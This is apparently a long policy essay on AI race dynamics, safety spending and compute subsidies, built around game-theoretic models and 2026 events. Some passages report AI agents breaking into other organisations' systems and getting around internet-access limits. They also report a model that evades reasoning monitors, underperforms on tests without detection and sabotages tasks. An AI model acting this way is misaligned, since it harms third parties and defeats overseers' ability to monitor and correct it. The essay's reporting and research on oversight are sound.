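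Safety practices can also spread by imitation. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) simulated populations of 100 to about 1,000 developers, each of which either always or never followed safety precautions. Developers raced against those they were connected to, and the more successful practice tended to spread.

When winning the race quickly is worth far more than the income along the way, unsafe practice can spread even though everyone would be better off safe. If ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast, this happens when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%. Above 33%, two safe developers do better than two unsafe ones. But an unsafe developer competing with a safe one takes the whole prize, so safety starts to win out only when the risk reaches 78%.

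Cimpeanu and colleagues found that unsafe practice was almost equally common whether every developer competed with every other or only with four or eight neighbours on a grid. It was much rarer when a few developers had very many connections and most had few. The researchers suggest that regulators could influence a whole industry by concentrating on a few well-connected participants.

This result probably applies better to the thousands of companies that build products with AI than to the frontier, where a handful of developers all compete with one another. The simulated developers also cannot change their behaviour during a race, for instance in response to a rival's unsafe move.

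### An experiment with people

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave in a simplified AI race. They recruited participants online, paired them and analysed the choices of 338. In each round, each player chose either Safe, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe, which moved them forward 1.5 steps and usually paid more. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

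The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. If the maximum was 60%, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% chance. Losers kept their small earnings from each round and faced no setback.

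From the second round on, players chose Unsafe 64% of the time when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted a difference between the two higher levels but found none. They also measured each player's taste for gambling beforehand and found that it did not predict unsafe choices.

In a further analysis that was not planned in advance, a rival's Unsafe choice in the previous round nearly doubled the odds that a player who had just chosen Safe would choose Unsafe next. In another regression, which allows for lasting differences between pairs, the odds rose by only about a third, and the increase fell just short of statistical significance.

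The effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had just chosen Safe, each extra step behind raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by about a third in one version of the analysis, which was barely statistically significant. A simpler version showed a slight effect in the opposite direction. Falling behind may well make people take more risks, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

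### Two possible outcomes at the same risk

The game's payoffs help to explain why 60% and 90% produced such similar behaviour. Suppose players could only choose Safe in every round or Unsafe in every round. A race lasts nine rounds on average. With p as the maximum risk, the expected points are:

| | Rival always safe | Rival always unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **Always safe** | 59 | 5.4 |
| **Always unsafe** | 121.6 × (1 − p) | 68 × (1 − p) |

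If the rival is always safe, a player does best to be safe too if p is at least 0.515. If the rival is always unsafe, a player does best to be unsafe if p is at most 0.921. All-safe and all-unsafe play are therefore both equilibria when p is between 0.515 and 0.921, much as in Fudenberg and Koh's middle range. Risks of 60% and 90% both fall between these thresholds, so the outcome can depend on what players expect of each other.

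The range disappears if players can change course during the race. Against a rival who is always safe, a player can choose Unsafe once and win by half a step. Over nine rounds, the risk of a setback from doing this is only 10%, even when the maximum risk is 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han compare four strategies, two of which copy the rival's last move, and find that always being safe is not an equilibrium at any of the three risk levels. At 90%, the only equilibrium among the four is to start safe and then copy the rival.

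The setback in this game hurts only the player who took the risk. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the harm developers impose on each other, which accounts for much of the result in Gan's model. Companies also have far more than £2 at stake, and they answer to boards and regulators.

### What developers have done

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors. This change is unusually direct evidence that rivalry affects safety policy. The new rule resembles the leader's behavior in the precipice model, where safety rises with the size of the lead. If every developer followed this rule and none was far ahead, none would pause.

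Yet both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their work later that year. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says the company then stopped part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI announced a broader pause in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic, whose models had also broken into other organisations' systems during tests, reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks.

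These pauses were probably expensive. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's compute spending in 2026 at about $50 billion, or $1.9 billion for two weeks. That is an upper limit on the cost of the idle machines, because OpenAI stopped only some of its training and could use the computers for other work. Delays to new products could have cost it more.

The pauses are still compatible with the racing models. In Gan's baseline, arriving two weeks after two equal rivals lowers a developer's chance of winning the prize only from 33.3% to 32.5%, while a year's delay would lower it to about 17%. A short pause after an alarming incident is therefore much easier to justify than the years of restraint that a common rule would require.

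The incidents may also have changed the developers' view of the danger, and higher risk favours restraint in Fudenberg and Koh's model. But each company had its own problems to fix, so the fact that both paused in the same summer does not show that one was following the other.

### What is known about safety budgets

Outsiders can see pauses and policies more easily than spending. Gan assumes 5% for safety research rather than estimating what any company spends. Tom's Hardware's account of Anthropic's share filing separates research and development from the cost of serving customers, but that division does not show how much of the research concerns safety. A safety budget would also be hard to define, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can both reduce accidents and make the product more useful.

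Six AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. It commits them to outside audits of their safety controls, but Gan notes that it does not require them to publish the results. The accord therefore may not provide the comparable figures over several years that outsiders need to check whether companies devote a smaller share of their compute to safety when a rival catches up.

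The most specific public promise dates from 2023, when OpenAI pledged in *Introducing Superalignment* to devote 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team doing this research in May 2024. Later that month, Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the work, that the team had never received the promised compute. Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk as the company grew. At the growth rate in Gan's model, a fixed amount of compute falls from 20% of a developer's total to 5% in a year.

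## How the price of compute affects safety

A developer that gets cheaper compute can buy more for both safety work and improving its models. The race models described so far take each developer's resources as given, so they do not show what a change in price would do. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) presents a model in which developers buy compute and decide how to divide it between safety and performance. In that model, whether cheaper compute makes a disaster more or less likely depends on how well performance scales with compute, how well safety scales with it, and how much harder a system is to keep safe as its performance improves.

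### How compute becomes performance and safety

Each developer uses x units of compute to improve its system's performance and y units to make the system safe. Performance p and safety s are then

p = B × x^β

s = A × y^α / p^θ

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work. Safety is the odds of avoiding a disaster, so a value of 9 means odds of nine to one, or a 90% chance.

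β (beta) is the percentage by which performance rises when a developer puts 1% more compute into it. α (alpha) is the same figure for safety. At 0.5, a developer has to quadruple its compute to double the result.

θ (theta) is the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1% and the compute spent on safety stays the same. It measures the safety-performance trade-off, the extent to which raising a system's performance makes a given level of safety harder to reach. An AI system that can run a company's computers for a week probably needs much more checking than one that only answers questions, which would make θ positive. But θ could be zero or negative if only safe systems perform well. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy if they kept crashing.

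Jensen and colleagues chose these formulas because experiments show that neural network performance tends to follow a power law in the compute used. They had much less evidence about safety, mainly results on a few benchmarks from 2021 and 2022.

Trager and Emery-Xu had already worked on the trade-off with other researchers. GovAI's *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App* lets users explore whether a safety breakthrough known to every company would make AI safer. *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* concludes that technical safety research alone may not be enough. That fits Gan's finding that developers in a race speed up when safety research improves.

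### The prize and the disaster

A developer's chance of winning the race, q, equals its share of total performance. A developer with twice the performance of its only rival has a two-thirds chance of winning. The winner gets a prize worth 1 and the loser gets nothing. If there is a disaster, nobody gets the prize and every developer also loses d.

Jensen and colleagues combine the developers' risks in two ways. In their main version, every developer can cause a disaster, whether or not it wins. If two developers each have a 90% chance of avoiding disaster, the chance that both do is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%. In the other version, only the winner can cause a disaster, so the chance of safety is 90%. The main version suits accidents that could happen in any laboratory, while the other suits dangers that arise only when a company deploys the leading system.

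With σ (sigma) as the joint chance of safety and r as the price of compute, a developer's expected payoff in the main version is

σ × q − (1 − σ) × d − r × (x + y).

Developers therefore care about safety only because a disaster would cost them the prize and d. They ignore the harm to everyone else.

### When cheaper compute lowers safety

Substituting the formula for performance into the one for safety gives

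s = (A / B^θ) × y^α / x^(θβ).

If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, the extra safety work multiplies its odds of safety by 2^α, while the extra performance divides them by 2^(θβ). The odds fall if θβ is greater than α, or

θ > α/β.

Jensen and colleagues find that the same condition determines whether a price cut lowers safety when all developers are identical and pay the same price. This result holds for both ways of combining risk.

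Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the threshold is 1, and two developers each start with nine-to-one odds of being safe. If θ is 1.5, doubling all compute multiplies each developer's odds by 2^(−0.25), or 0.84, and the chance that both are safe falls from 81% to about 78%. If θ is 0.5, doubling compute multiplies the odds by 1.19, and the chance that both are safe rises to about 84%.

These figures keep the split between safety and performance fixed, but developers also change the split when the price changes. In equilibrium, each of the two developers spends

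r × y = α × σ × (½ + d) / (1 + s)

on safety and

r × x = β × σ × [¼ − θ × (½ + d) / (1 + s)]

on performance. The ¼ comes from the contest: when the race is even, 1% more performance raises a developer's chance of winning by a quarter of a percentage point. The price does not appear on the right-hand side of either equation. At a given level of safety, developers therefore spend the same amount of money whatever the price, and halving the price doubles both kinds of compute. If safety then falls, 1 + s shrinks, and both developers move some of their money from performance to safety.

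When a disaster would cost a tenth of the prize and θ is 1.5, halving the price of compute leads developers to raise the share they devote to safety from 27% to 30%. The joint chance of safety then falls to 79.5%, rather than the 78% it would reach if the split stayed fixed. When θ is 0.5, they cut the share from 21% to 19%, and the chance rises to 83% rather than 84%. In both cases, changing the split reduces the effect of the price but doesn't reverse it.

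The effect of a typical subsidy is much smaller. If a state waives a 6% sales tax, a developer can buy at most 6% more compute for the same money. At a fixed split and a θ of 1.5, this would lower the joint chance of safety from 81% to 80.8%. If compute instead quadrupled in a year, the rate Gan assumes, the chance would fall to about 75%.

The condition also means that the third step of the argument about AI risk, that cheaper compute speeds up capabilities more than safety, needs correcting. This difference in speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety to fall. If α is 0.25 and β is 0.5, performance scales twice as fast as safety work, but cheaper compute still makes systems safer as long as θ is below 0.5. If α and β are equal, cheaper compute makes systems less safe when θ is above 1. The argument therefore has to include both how fast each kind of research advances and how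 much harder it is to make better systems safe.

### Subsidising one developer

A subsidy for a single developer changes who is ahead, which can matter more than the price itself. Jensen and colleagues find that a large enough subsidy for one developer can bring the chance of a disaster as close to zero as a government likes, provided d is above zero. The favoured developer gets so far ahead that it no longer needs to concentrate on performance and can use its cheap compute for safety.

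A moderate subsidy can do harm because it also changes the rival's incentives. The table compares a developer's gain from 1% more performance with its gain from a 1% rise in the chance of a safe outcome. A higher number means a stronger reason to favour performance. The loss from a disaster is again a tenth of the prize, and the comparison leaves out how better performance reduces safety.

| Chances of winning | Favourite | Underdog |
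|---|---|---|
| **50% and 50%** | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| **80% and 20%** | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| **99% and 1%** | 0.01 | 0.09 |

When one developer pulls moderately ahead, it has less reason to favour performance over safety, but its rival has more. The rival is less likely to win the prize, so it loses less if a disaster destroys the prize. Once the rival has almost no chance of winning, it gains little from extra performance and still wants to avoid d, the loss it would suffer in a disaster. If d were zero, a developer with no hope of winning would have no reason to be careful, so d has to be above zero.

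Governments that cannot afford an enormous subsidy have to decide which developer to support. Jensen and colleagues compared two developers, one of them twice as productive at improving performance, and halved the price for one, the other or both. When θ is moderately high, subsidising the more productive developer is the best option, because a larger lead lets it spend more on safety. When θ is higher still, no subsidy is best, though subsidising the more productive developer is still better than subsidising the less productive one. When θ is low and either developer can cause a disaster, it is better to subsidise the less productive developer, because widening the gap would push that developer to cut corners on safety.

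The effect of subsidising the more cautious developer depends on what caution means. A developer might be cautious because it thinks safety is hard to achieve, which Jensen and colleagues represent as a belief that A is low. They vary how easy its rival thinks safety is. If only the winner can cause a disaster and the rival thinks safety is trivially easy, subsidising the cautious developer is better. If the rival is only somewhat more relaxed, subsidising the rival can be safer. If either developer can cause a disaster, subsidising the cautious one is not guaranteed to be better, even when their beliefs differ greatly.

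A developer might also be cautious because it would suffer more from a disaster. In that case it is often better to subsidise its less cautious rival. A rival that gets ahead is under less pressure to cut safety, and the cautious developer does not cut much in response. If the cautious developer gets ahead instead, the rival cuts safety to catch up, and the cautious developer may be unable to make up for the added risk.

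These results apply to developers that want to win and value safety only because a disaster would harm them. Jensen and colleagues note that a developer concerned purely with safety would behave differently. A government would also find it hard to tell which developers are cautious, since any company has reason to appear cautious when a subsidy depends on it.

### What happens when rivals match the subsidy

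Jensen and colleagues do not consider governments that match one another's subsidies, but their model suggests that if two identical developers end up with the same discount, the result for a uniform price applies. The benefit of a large subsidy for one developer depends on its rival not getting one too.

Solving the equations for the earlier example, with θ at 1.5 and a disaster cost of a tenth of the prize, gives these chances of a safe outcome:

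| Price the first developer pays | Rival pays full price | Rival pays the same |
|---|---|---|
| **Full price** | 81% | 81% |
| **Half** | 80.4% | 79.5% |
| **A tenth** | 80.5% | 75.8% |
| **A hundredth** | 82.9% | 70.2% |

A 50% or 90% discount for one developer makes a disaster slightly more likely, even if nobody matches it. A 99% discount improves safety, but the developer then buys about 46 times as much compute, and its government pays about four times the value of the prize. If the rival's government matches that discount, the chance of disaster rises from 19% to 30%.

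No subsidy described so far comes close to 99%. Virginia's exemption saves companies about 6% on equipment, and Shenzhen covers up to half the cost of compute. When θ is above the threshold, subsidies of this size slightly reduce safety, and matching them reduces it further. With θ at 0.5, the same matching would make a disaster less likely.

In the example, a government can give the first developer a 57% chance of winning by either halving that developer's compute price or doubling the rival's. Halving the first developer's price lowers the joint chance of safety to 80.4%, while doubling the rival's raises it to 81.9%. Export controls could therefore look better than subsidies on this measure, though the example leaves out any attempt by the rival to evade them.

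### What the model leaves out

Jensen and colleagues solved the model for many combinations of numbers and accepted a claim if it held every time, but they did not prove their claims. For two identical developers with separate risks, the equations for spending support the threshold directly, because the price drops out when θ equals α/β. The claims about developers that differ rest on the numerical checks alone, so there may be exceptions in cases they did not test.

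The model has a single period, in which developers buy compute and the race ends. Real safety research takes time, and some of it may not go faster with more chips. Gan assumes that half of what developers normally learn about safety needs no dedicated compute and that the rest depends on the share of compute they give it, not the amount. Capability research speeds up by about 41% when compute doubles. By Gan's formula, three racing developers that suddenly had twice as much compute and kept the same shares would finish the takeoff period in 14.4 months instead of 18, leaving a fifth less time to learn about safety. The chance of catastrophe would rise from 75% to slightly above 81%.

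Cheaper compute is dangerous in that calculation largely because Gan assumes that more compute does not speed up safety learning. The result could change if automated researchers can turn more compute into more safety knowledge each month. Timing would matter too. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) treats safety knowledge as a stock that reduces every later danger, so compute that becomes cheap early can do more good than the same compute near the end.

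Jensen and colleagues also assume a fixed number of developers. Cheap compute could let another company reach the frontier, which raises risk in most of the race models. It could also keep a struggling developer in a race it would otherwise leave. Either effect would make subsidies more dangerous than the model implies.

The prize in the model is also fixed. In practice, a better system earns more money even if its developer has no rivals, so a developer with a huge lead might keep spending on performance. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that their result for very large subsidies would then not strictly hold.

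However, Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that capability research can enlarge a reasonable developer's safety budget. If usefulness has diminishing returns, a developer that already has plenty of it can give up more for safety. This is more plausible for a company with a comfortable lead than for one in a close race.

Compute is also the only input in the model. If safety work depends mainly on a few experienced researchers, cheap chips will not help it much, so α and the threshold α/β will be low. Even a mild trade-off is then enough for cheaper compute to reduce safety. Whether compute can replace those researchers therefore matters to the argument.

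### Does safety work scale with compute?

The best recent evidence comes from *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, researchers in Anthropic's fellowship programme. They asked AI agents to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in other AI models, including deception, flattery and obeying instructions hidden in documents. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, read earlier research, proposed a training method, tested it for about half an hour on one chip and used the score to choose what to try next.

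The agents improved all ten behaviours. Their best methods also worked on tests they had not seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that for deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model and a perfect score, while human researchers closed 20%. The comparison favours the agents, because the human researchers could not test and revise the ideas they submitted, and the agents' figure is the best of many attempts.

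An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while Chen and colleagues paid the human researchers $150 an hour. If compute can do work that used to need scarce specialists, then α is higher now than when Jensen and colleagues wrote, and cheaper compute helps safety more.

Chen and colleagues also ran two larger, week-long experiments, which give a rough idea of how fast returns diminish. In each, twelve agents with eight chips apiece tried to correct ten problems at once in a single model. The scores combine how many problems improved and by how much.

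| Best score after | GLM-4-32B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
| **2 hours** | 11.2 | 4.2 |
| **1 day** | 17.1 | 20.2 |
| **3 days** | 18.3 | 38.7 |
| **7 days** | 21.6 | 38.7 |

Between the second hour and the end of the week, the agents' total use of compute grew 84-fold. The best score roughly doubled for the first model and rose ninefold for the second. If these scores were the safety measure in Jensen and colleagues' model, α would be about 0.15 for the first and 0.5 for the second. With β at 0.5, the threshold for θ would be 0.3 for the first and 1 for the second. This range is too wide to show how cheaper compute would affect safety, and the scores do not measure the odds of a disaster.

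Higher scores may also overstate the improvement in behaviour. Chen and colleagues took four deception methods from different points in the ranking and had another AI model question the results in simulated conversations. The bad-behaviour score was 8.1 out of 10 for a method near the bottom, 5.4 for one near the middle and 5.7 for the top-ranked method. Most of the improvement in behaviour had come by the middle of the ranking. They found a similar pattern for hidden instructions, but tested too few methods to establish that the improvement levels off.

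Some of the safety gains would have made the models less useful. In the week-long experiment on the first model, Chen and colleagues rejected the version with the highest safety score, 48, because it refused too many harmless requests. The best version that passed their checks scored 21.6. In the main experiments, the models' ability to follow instructions fell in all ten cases, though each drop was small enough to be due to chance. A developer in a close race might well accept the lower safety score to keep its product helpful.

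Chen and colleagues warn that safety may improve more slowly than capability even if agents do much of the work. Their agents could try hundreds of ideas because each test was short. Some dangerous behaviour may appear only when a system works for days on its own, and developers would then need many long, expensive runs to observe it. Cheaper compute would help them pay for those runs, but each run would still have to cover days of work.

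### Does better performance make safety harder?

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, is evidence on both sides. Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers check it for bad intentions, usually with another AI model. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is harder to monitor this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being detected, and it sometimes sabotaged a task unnoticed. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's technical report, which calls the decrease in monitorability substantial.

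Yet Astra behaved better than Sol on most of OpenAI's other measures. It was harder to trick into giving harmful help, and in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks it received about half as many warnings for serious misbehaviour. Because OpenAI had also increased its safety work between the two models, the comparison cannot isolate θ, the effect on safety of raising performance without increasing safety work.

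OpenAI now monitors all customer use of Astra that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute. This kind of safety work needs more compute as customers use the model more, so a lower compute price makes it easier to afford. Monitoring becomes less effective if the model's reasoning no longer reveals what the model is doing.

Astra's design, as well as its capability, may have contributed to the loss of monitorability. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI used looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers several times and can do some of their reasoning without writing it down. Several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the design and taking it further. If developers choose such designs for their efficiency, expensive compute could encourage them to build models that are harder to monitor. Jensen and colleagues' model does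 not include this possible harm from higher compute prices.

Developers may also be able to repair some of the damage. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) took three models whose written reasoning had become a poor guide to their behaviour and trained them to make it more informative. The training restored most or all of the informativeness their reasoning had lost. But these were test models with known defects, and the result does not show that the method would work on a system as capable as Astra.

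More general evidence comes from attempts to have weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) measures how often this succeeds in four games when the stronger system leads by 400 Elo points in general ability. A chess player with that lead in Elo rating would score about ten points for each one the opponent scored. Oversight succeeded 52% of the time in a debating game but only 9% to 14% of the time in the other three, and less often when the supervised system was even stronger. These results suggest a positive θ if supervisors improve more slowly than the systems they supervise.

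Better AI can also improve the supervisors. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) finds that automation could widen or narrow the gap between the oversight that AI research needs and the oversight that companies carry out. In one of Chen and colleagues' experiments, Claude Sonnet 5, a slightly weaker model, spent about 60 hours correcting an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The corrected version closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released after its full safety training.

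Developers may not always notice when safety gets worse. Anthropic reviewed its models' break-ins at other organisations and found that biased reasoning, one of the problems involved, had become less common in newer models. But its pre-release tests had not revealed misbehaviour this serious. If tests miss the worst behaviour, a developer may overestimate A, the productivity of its safety work, and spend too little on safety even by its own standards.

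The evidence for a positive θ is therefore fairly good where safety depends on people or weaker models supervising stronger ones, but weak for how models behave in general. In Jensen and colleagues' model, a price cut makes a disaster more likely only if θ exceeds α/β. None of these studies shows that it does, so the claim that cheaper compute reduces safety is plausible but unproven. A test would have to raise performance while holding safety work constant, and then measure separately how much of any lost safety developers could recover by spending more compute on safety.

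## Safety conditions on subsidies and agreements to limit them

To keep compute subsidies from making AI more dangerous, governments can pay for safety work, attach conditions to the compute they subsidise, or agree with rivals to subsidise less. Rivalry threatens all three. Another government can make developers a better offer or stay out of the agreement, and developers can break promises that nobody can check.

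### Rewards and penalties in a race

*Mediating artificial intelligence developments through negative and positive incentives* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2020) models developers that reward or punish one another. It uses the same race as Cimpeanu and colleagues, in which a developer that ignores safety can move 1.5 times as fast. Without incentives, unsafe practice tends to spread, leaving everyone worse off, when the chance of disaster is between 33% and 78%.

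In one version, a safe developer that sees a rival cut corners slows the rival down in the next round, for instance by reporting it to the authorities. This also slows the safe developer. If each loses 0.75 steps per round, the unsafe developer still wins, but so slowly that the upper end of the dangerous range falls from 78% to about 67%. If the penalty stops both developers completely, the dangerous range disappears.

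In another version, safe developers speed one another up by sharing staff or knowledge. The upper end of the range is then

1 − (1 + gain − cost)/4.5,

where the gain is the speed the recipient gets and the cost is the speed the giver loses. A reward that adds one step and costs half a step also lowers the limit to 67%. A reward that costs as much as it gives achieves nothing, whereas a penalty can work on those terms.

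Developers that accept rewards without giving any do better than those that give them, so givers remain rare. A government could avoid this problem by paying for the reward itself, though Han and colleagues leave such schemes to later work. They favour rewards when the level of risk is unknown, because strong penalties can suppress useful innovation if the risk turns out to be low. They think penalties may work better when the risk is clearly high.

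Cheap compute for careful developers is a reward of this kind, since it makes them faster. The added speed is harmless in this model because a developer that takes precautions runs no risk at any speed. In Gan's model, speed itself is dangerous, so the same reward could increase the risk.

### Paying for safety work

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, compares subsidies for safety work with fines, audits and minimum safety levels. One company supplies an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it as a chatbot. Accidents, such as bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, cost the businesses money. They can make accidents rarer by training the model on more safety data, and the total amount they aim for is proportional to

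(b/λ)^(1/(1+β)).

Here b is how costly accidents are, λ is the price of safety training, and β measures how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases.

If β is 0.5, halving the price of training or doubling the cost of accidents leads to 59% more training and 21% fewer accidents. But the businesses would much prefer the lower price. If the supplier does no extra safety training, a government that pays half the price reduces the businesses' combined bill for training and accidents by 21%, while fines that double the cost of accidents raise that bill by 59%.

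Some of the subsidy replaces private money. Only 37% of the subsidised training is new, while the government pays for 50%, so the businesses spend less of their own money than before. Compute vouchers have the same effect when the subsidy rate exceeds the share of subsidised compute that would not have been bought without the subsidy.

Minimum safety levels and audits of the supplier cost taxpayers little, but strict ones reduce profits and could drive the supplier out of the market. Tsoy also finds that the supplier may invest too little because its customers keep part of the benefit. A subsidy to the supplier could correct this, and the government could recover some of the cost by taxing the industry.

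Tsoy's model covers everyday failures, not catastrophes, and assumes that regulators enforce their rules perfectly. It also has only one supplier, so it leaves out any race at the frontier.

Jensen and colleagues' model of compute prices does include a race, and it suggests that a subsidy's effect on safety depends heavily on what the subsidized compute is used for. In the earlier example with θ at 1.5, halving the price of all compute lowers the joint chance of a safe outcome from 81% to 79.5%. Halving only the price of compute used for safety raises it to about 84%, because developers use 74% more compute for safety and only 13% more for performance. A subsidy can therefore improve safety even where cheaper compute in general would reduce it, provided the government can prevent developers from using the subsidized compute for performance.

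### Compute with conditions

Keeping safety compute separate from capability compute is difficult because a developer can move its own compute between the two. Suppose a developer has 100 units and uses five for safety, and a government gives it another five that it may use only for safety. The developer can use the new units for its existing safety work and move its own five to capability research, which obeys the rule but does not increase safety work.

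A contract therefore has to set a minimum for the developer's total safety work, including work it would have done anyway. The minimum should be a share of the developer's compute, because a fixed amount soon becomes trivial as the developer grows. The contract also has to define safety work, give an inspector access to records of what the machines ran, and specify what the developer must repay if it breaks the terms. Gan's results suggest that a developer might respond to a minimum safety share by moving compute from customers to capability research, so the contract may need to limit that shift as well.

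It is easier to reserve compute for researchers who are not competing to build the most advanced AI. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, launched the Alignment Project in 2025 to fund outside research on keeping AI systems under control. The support includes free cloud computing from Amazon. Most recipients are not building frontier models, so they have less reason to divert the compute to capability research.

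The American CHIPS Act shows that large subsidies can carry security terms. A chip maker that breaks the limits on expanding in China may have to repay its whole award. But these terms concern where companies make chips, and neither they nor the British scheme requires a frontier developer to spend its own money on AI safety.

Governments do not always enforce even simple conditions. Texas has exempted some data centres that did not meet its requirements, which are far easier to check than the purpose of a training run. A government can also drop conditions later, as the United States did with Intel's remaining milestones.

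A developer can also refuse a contract because of its safety conditions. Suppose one government offers $1 billion of compute on safety terms that would cost the developer $300 million to meet, while another offers $800 million of compute with no conditions. The conditional offer is worth $700 million to the developer, so to make the better offer, the first government has to add more than $100 million or relax its terms. Conditions are therefore hardest to maintain where governments compete hardest for developers, unless those governments agree to impose the same ones.

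### Offering speed instead of money

Governments may have more bargaining power over permits than over money. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, models the value of a 100-megawatt data centre in ten countries. In the United States, it would be worth about $10 billion over its life. A one-year delay would cost its owner about $550 million, a three-month delay $178 million, and the loss of typical state tax incentives $338 million. By these figures, opening about seven months sooner is worth as much as the tax incentives.

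Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue against subsidising data centres through tax cuts or cheap power. They would prefer governments to speed up permits and grid connections for projects that meet certain criteria, such as using clean energy or paying for grid upgrades. None of the criteria they list concerns AI safety, but a government could add some. The threat of a slower permit would press a developer to comply only if it could not easily build or rent data centres elsewhere.

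Their case against subsidies is stronger between countries than between American states. They estimate that a large data centre takes 24 months to start running in the United States and 42 in Germany, a gap few tax breaks could make up for. But between two states with similar waiting times, the $338 million could easily decide where a company builds. It is 3.4% of an American data centre's value, almost as much as the 3.5% advantage the United Arab Emirates has over the United States in their model.

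Governments can also match one another's faster permits. Developers would then get compute sooner everywhere, and taxpayers would save money without a slowdown in capabilities. Phillips-Robins and colleagues say they want a gain for democracies relative to other countries, not an overall acceleration, but faster permits would speed up construction in every democracy that adopted them.

They also propose a loose coalition of democracies that would make it easier to invest in one another's data centres, do joint research on AI safety and share standards for transparency and incident reporting. They argue that a clear lead over authoritarian countries would relieve the pressure to cut corners on safety. The precipice model supports this, since a leader that is further ahead can put more effort into safety. But a lead for the coalition would not stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which are all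 in the same country, from racing one another. Common testing rules would help more because they would bind all three companies.

### When restraint helps a rival

The main argument against restraint is that rivals will not join in. Phillips-Robins and colleagues use this argument against a proposed American moratorium on data centres, which they say would give up the benefits of AI and leave its development to authoritarian competitors. They also think authoritarian governments are more likely to hide failures, so a catastrophe could become more likely if the United States lost its lead.

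This argument is weaker against ending subsidies than against halting construction. By their own account, data centres that can get online are profitable enough not to need public money. A government that withdraws a large subsidy alone still puts its developer at a disadvantage. The table extends the earlier contest for a $100 billion prize to three developers in three countries. Each government at first pays half of its developer's compute costs, and then two of them agree to stop.

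| Who still subsidises | Each member's chance of winning | Outsider's chance | Total compute, in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All three** | 33% | 33% | 133 |
| **Only the outsider** | 20% | 60% | 80 |
| **Nobody** | 33% | 33% | 67 |

The agreement removes most of the extra compute even though one government stays out. But the two members' combined chance of winning falls from 67% to 40%, which a government worried about its security might find unacceptable. If the government outside it is the least careful of the three, the agreement could make a disaster more likely even with less compute.

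### European and world trade rules

The European Union has unusually strong limits on subsidies among its members. Its treaties generally forbid aid that favours particular companies or goods and distorts trade between member countries, unless the European Commission approves it or an exemption applies. Governments normally have to notify the Commission and wait for its decision before paying, and they have to recover any unlawful aid. These rules can bind an unwilling government, but enforcement can take years. In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to recover about €13 billion of tax from Apple, and the EU's highest court upheld the order in 2024.

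The European Union's state-aid rules are designed to prevent subsidy races among its members, but they do not bind governments outside the Union. So in 2023 the Commission began to let members match subsidies that companies could get elsewhere for certain clean-technology projects. Germany then gained approval to give €902 million in aid to the battery maker Northvolt, which might otherwise have built its plant in the United States.

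World Trade Organization rules cover many more countries but are looser. They ban subsidies that depend on exporting or on using domestic goods. Members can challenge other subsidies for particular companies or industries if those subsidies harm their interests. The rules apply to goods, such as chips, but no comparable rules cover services, such as rented computing. Members must report their subsidies, but many do not. Since the end of 2019, a government that loses a case has been able to block the ruling by appealing, because the appeals court has no judges to hear the case.

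Neither set of rules considers whether a subsidy makes AI safer. A government could comply with both while subsidising a careless developer.

### The truce between Kansas and Missouri

The border between Kansas and Missouri runs through the Kansas City area, and for years both states paid companies to move across it. *Interjurisdictional Competition and Coordination* (Kim, 2023) reports that between 2009 and 2019 Kansas spent $199 million to attract 7,449 jobs from Missouri, while Missouri spent $212 million to attract 6,565 from Kansas. Kansas gained a net 884 jobs, and the two states together spent about $465,000 for each of them.

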